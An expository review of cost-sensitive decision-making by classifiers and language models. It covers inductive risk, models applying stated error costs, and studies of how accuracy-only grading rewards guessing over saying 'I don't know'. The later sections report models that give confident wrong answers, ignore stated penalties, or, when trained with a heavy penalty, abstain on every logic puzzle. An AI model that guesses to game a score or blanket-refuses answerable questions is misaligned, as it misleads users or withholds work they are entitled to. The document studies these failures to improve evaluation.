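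The link between losses and thresholds supports a stronger argument for Rudner's position than the one he made. A developer who trains a model to report probabilities has to choose a proper loss, and that choice determines how much weight each threshold gets. Squared error, for example, weights every threshold equally, even if the developer chose it without thinking about costs. For a flexible model with ample data, the choice of loss makes no difference, and Jeffrey's division of labour works. For a limited model, it affects how costly the errors will be.

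*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Koray Karaca, 2021) applies Rudner's argument to binary classifiers. In philosophy, inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Karaca argues that building a classifier means minimising this risk for its intended uses, and that the data alone do not determine which model to build. Developers therefore have to assign costs to the two kinds of error. Karaca considers this a social value judgement and argues that developers should base it on the values of the model's users.

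The argument is most convincing for a classifier that outputs only labels, because its developer has set the threshold for everyone. It is weaker for one that outputs good probabilities. Patients deciding about prostate cancer treatment may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects would be. If the model gives them a probability, each can apply their own threshold.

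Developers can also assign costs without noticing. Flores and colleagues discuss David Hand's observation that, for a calibrated model, AUC amounts to an average cost over thresholds drawn from the model's own scores. If most patients receive scores near 2%, most of the weight goes to thresholds near 2%, which treats a missed cancer as about 49 times as bad as a false alarm. But the scores estimate how common the disease is, which doesn't determine how harmful it is to miss. AUC also applies different costs to two models whose scores differ.

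Flores and colleagues would ask experts for a plausible range of costs. Kang and Mussmann derived costs from annotators' votes, which also puts people's judgements into numbers, but disagreement about a label is not the same as the harm from getting it wrong. With either method, someone has to choose whose judgements to use. Surgeons and patients could reasonably give different ranges for the same operation, and the model that is best for one range may not be best for the other.

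## Language models told what their mistakes cost

If a surgeon and a patient disagree about how much harm an error would do, each could give a language model their own costs in the prompt. The model then works as a classifier whose costs can change with every request. To choose well, it has to estimate a probability, find the costs in the prompt and combine the two.

### Choosing between ACT and HOLD

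*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests these steps separately. In each case, the model reads evidence about an event and chooses between ACT, which is right if the event happens, and HOLD, which is right if it doesn't. In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The prompt includes the costs but not this threshold.

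They wrote 200 such cases from 20 public data sets in fields such as finance, medicine and education. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, whose thresholds range from 9.1% to 90.9%. They described the costs in eight ways, for instance as an insurance policy, a bet or a ratio.

Each model first estimated the probability of the event five times without being told any costs, and these estimates were averaged. In a fresh conversation, the model then received the same evidence together with the costs, and reported both a probability and a decision. Suppose a model first gives a student a 6% chance of dropping out, which is too low to justify offering support at the stated costs. If it reports 20% once it sees the costs, and so offers support, its estimate has shifted even though the evidence is the same. If it still reports 6% but offers support, it has misapplied the costs. Both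 errors lead to the same decision, so a test of the decision alone could not distinguish them.

Language models generate text partly at random, so two reports can differ even when the costs have no effect. Yamin and colleagues estimated this random difference and removed it. For example, an average shift of 0.13 with a random part of 0.05 leaves √(0.13² − 0.05²) = 0.12.

In tests of six small open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, a quarter to a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just reported when the prompt asked for a short answer. Larger models did little better. Mentioning the costs also shifted the reported probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond random variation. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three models, but the other three still made many more.

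### What fine-tuning changed

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the task. The target for each example was the model's own earlier probability and the decision with the lowest expected cost under that probability. They did not use the true outcomes, so this training taught the models to make decisions consistent with their probabilities, not to make the probabilities more accurate.

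After fine-tuning on worked calculations, the same three models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. Fine-tuning on short answers helped all six models and reduced the shift in their probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12.

The improvements carried over unevenly to new material. Models fine-tuned on short answers applied the costs about as well on new subjects, but their beliefs shifted two or three times as much. New kinds of cost description hardly moved the beliefs, but the models misapplied the costs in 16% to 43% of cases. Three of the models fine-tuned on worked calculations did worse on such descriptions than they had with a step-by-step prompt before fine-tuning.

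In another test, half of the prompts replaced one or both costs with irrelevant information of similar length, such as that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The threshold can't be calculated without the cost of unneeded support, so the right response when that cost is missing is to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. When giving short answers, the original models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases, whereas labelling every prompt complete would have scored 50%.

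Fine-tuning on short answers raised this figure to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the other five. But when no costs were missing, the models still misapplied them in 12% to 27% of cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore paired two fine-tuned models. One checks whether any cost is missing and passes complete cases to the other, which makes the decision. For five of the six models, the pair responded correctly in 88% to 99% of cases and did better than a single model doing both jobs.

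These tests do not measure whether the probabilities are right, so a model that gave every student a 1% chance of dropping out and always chose HOLD would make neither error. Earlier evaluations had found the largest models fairly coherent, so the results matter most to organisations that need to run a small model on their own computers.

When the costs are already numbers, a bank can avoid both errors without fine-tuning. It can ask the model for the probability before mentioning any costs, then use ordinary software to compare that probability with the threshold. A model that handles the costs itself is more useful when they are described only in prose, but the fine-tuned models did worst on unfamiliar descriptions.

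### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Abstaining can also be the best response to a factual question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading language models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is more than abstaining scores however small p is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher average score than "I don't know".

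Developers use such scores to choose and adjust their models. Kalai and colleagues conclude that this helps hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist even though developers want to eliminate them. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" less credit than an answer rated fair that contains false statements.

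*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The last column below adds the average score if each wrong answer costs one point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
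| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other model. The order reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 points.

### A penalty stated in the question

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p)·L

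on average, which is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets t = L/(1 + L), which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) An equivalent rule awards 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. It changes only the unit and baseline of the scores, and Elkan showed that such changes never affect the best decision.

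Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error would do, but that harm depends on the application and the user. A stated threshold is at least clear to everyone, even if it is arbitrary. It also allows one model to be the best at every threshold. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a model that tends to guess when unsure will score best when the penalty is small, and one that tends to abstain will score best when it is large.

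A model that follows the rule well should do better than one that always abstains. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model does better than always abstaining exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t.

### How models respond to stated penalties

Many language models hardly change their behavior when told the penalty for a mistake. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, although a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same with a set of questions that included harder ones. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding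 whether to answer made almost no difference.

A model can also be right to keep answering when the required confidence rises. In *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a model that interprets images answered every question when told to answer only if it was more than 25% confident, and 99.8% of questions when the threshold was 80%. About 82% of its answers were right, so even at the higher threshold, answering everything scored slightly higher than abstaining.

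The *Nature* study found a stronger response. All four models it tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

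The study also tested whether the new grading would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would count against it on a leaderboard. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the penalty was stated and from 0.05 to 0.28 when it was not. Changing the grading is therefore enough to reward caution, though stating the penalty also lets the model adjust.

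### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model can abstain more often without applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this in 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the abstention rate, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

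Without the line, the higher threshold reduced abstentions by 5.5 points. For one version, up to 40% of the questions had decisions that no fixed confidence could explain, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and the exact probability that it was correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still averaged only 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy does not fully explain their failure to follow the rule.

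Larger models seem able to make this comparison when it is their only task. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told models that a right answer would earn nothing and a wrong one would lose a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the same payoffs came as a plain gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

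Wu and colleagues then asked for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate requests. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, this improved the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the 0 that the models would have scored by refusing every question. When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, the separate requests reduced the average score, because the models refused questions that they would have done better to guess.

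### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead ask the model for its confidence and use software to decide whether to show the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions, with penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved but still scored below zero.

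Wang and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. Their table also shows that the models' reported confidence was poorly calibrated. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points. Software that compares such confidence values with the right threshold will still accept many wrong answers.

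Recalibration helps only if the calibration data resemble the questions that users ask. Moon recalibrated the models' assessments of their own answers and applied the threshold in software. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the calibration data came from the test questions, but it did worse than that line at a threshold of 75% when the data came from a different quiz collection.

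### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues put the costs into training instead. They rewarded a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, and trained a separate copy for each value of L. On competition mathematics problems, the results at the two extremes were:

| Penalty in training | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
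| 0 | 11.4% | Almost none | 88.6% |
| 10 | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

If scoring deducts 10 points for each error, the model trained without a penalty averages about −0.25 and the one trained with it about 0.35. Whenever errors were penalized, separately trained models also scored higher than a model trained to report its confidence, with a threshold applied afterwards. This supports cost-sensitive training when the penalty is fixed. But the penalty can be too strong. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle.

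This method builds one threshold into each model, just as training on human feedback builds in one set of preferences, so a user with different costs needs a different copy. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. A model trained on the average penalty did slightly better than this single model, which suggests that training had left the single model largely insensitive to the stated penalty.

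*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method for confidence targets that change between requests, and reports fine control over them without outside software. Moon had less success with another method. A model trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions on individual questions too often broke the rule it was trained on.

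### Limits of a stated penalty

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that its confidence matches its chance of being right. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time can follow a 75% confidence threshold perfectly and still lose an average of one point per answer.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real requests. A test that states the penalties cannot show whether a model would recognise, without being told, that one question is more serious than another. Grading with hidden penalties suited to each question could test this, but someone would have to judge how much harm each error would do.

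A single penalty also treats all wrong answers to a question alike. Suppose the question is how many people a lift can safely carry, and the right answer is eight. "Seven" and "twelve" would both lose 3 points under the 75% rule, but only "twelve" could lead someone to overload the lift.
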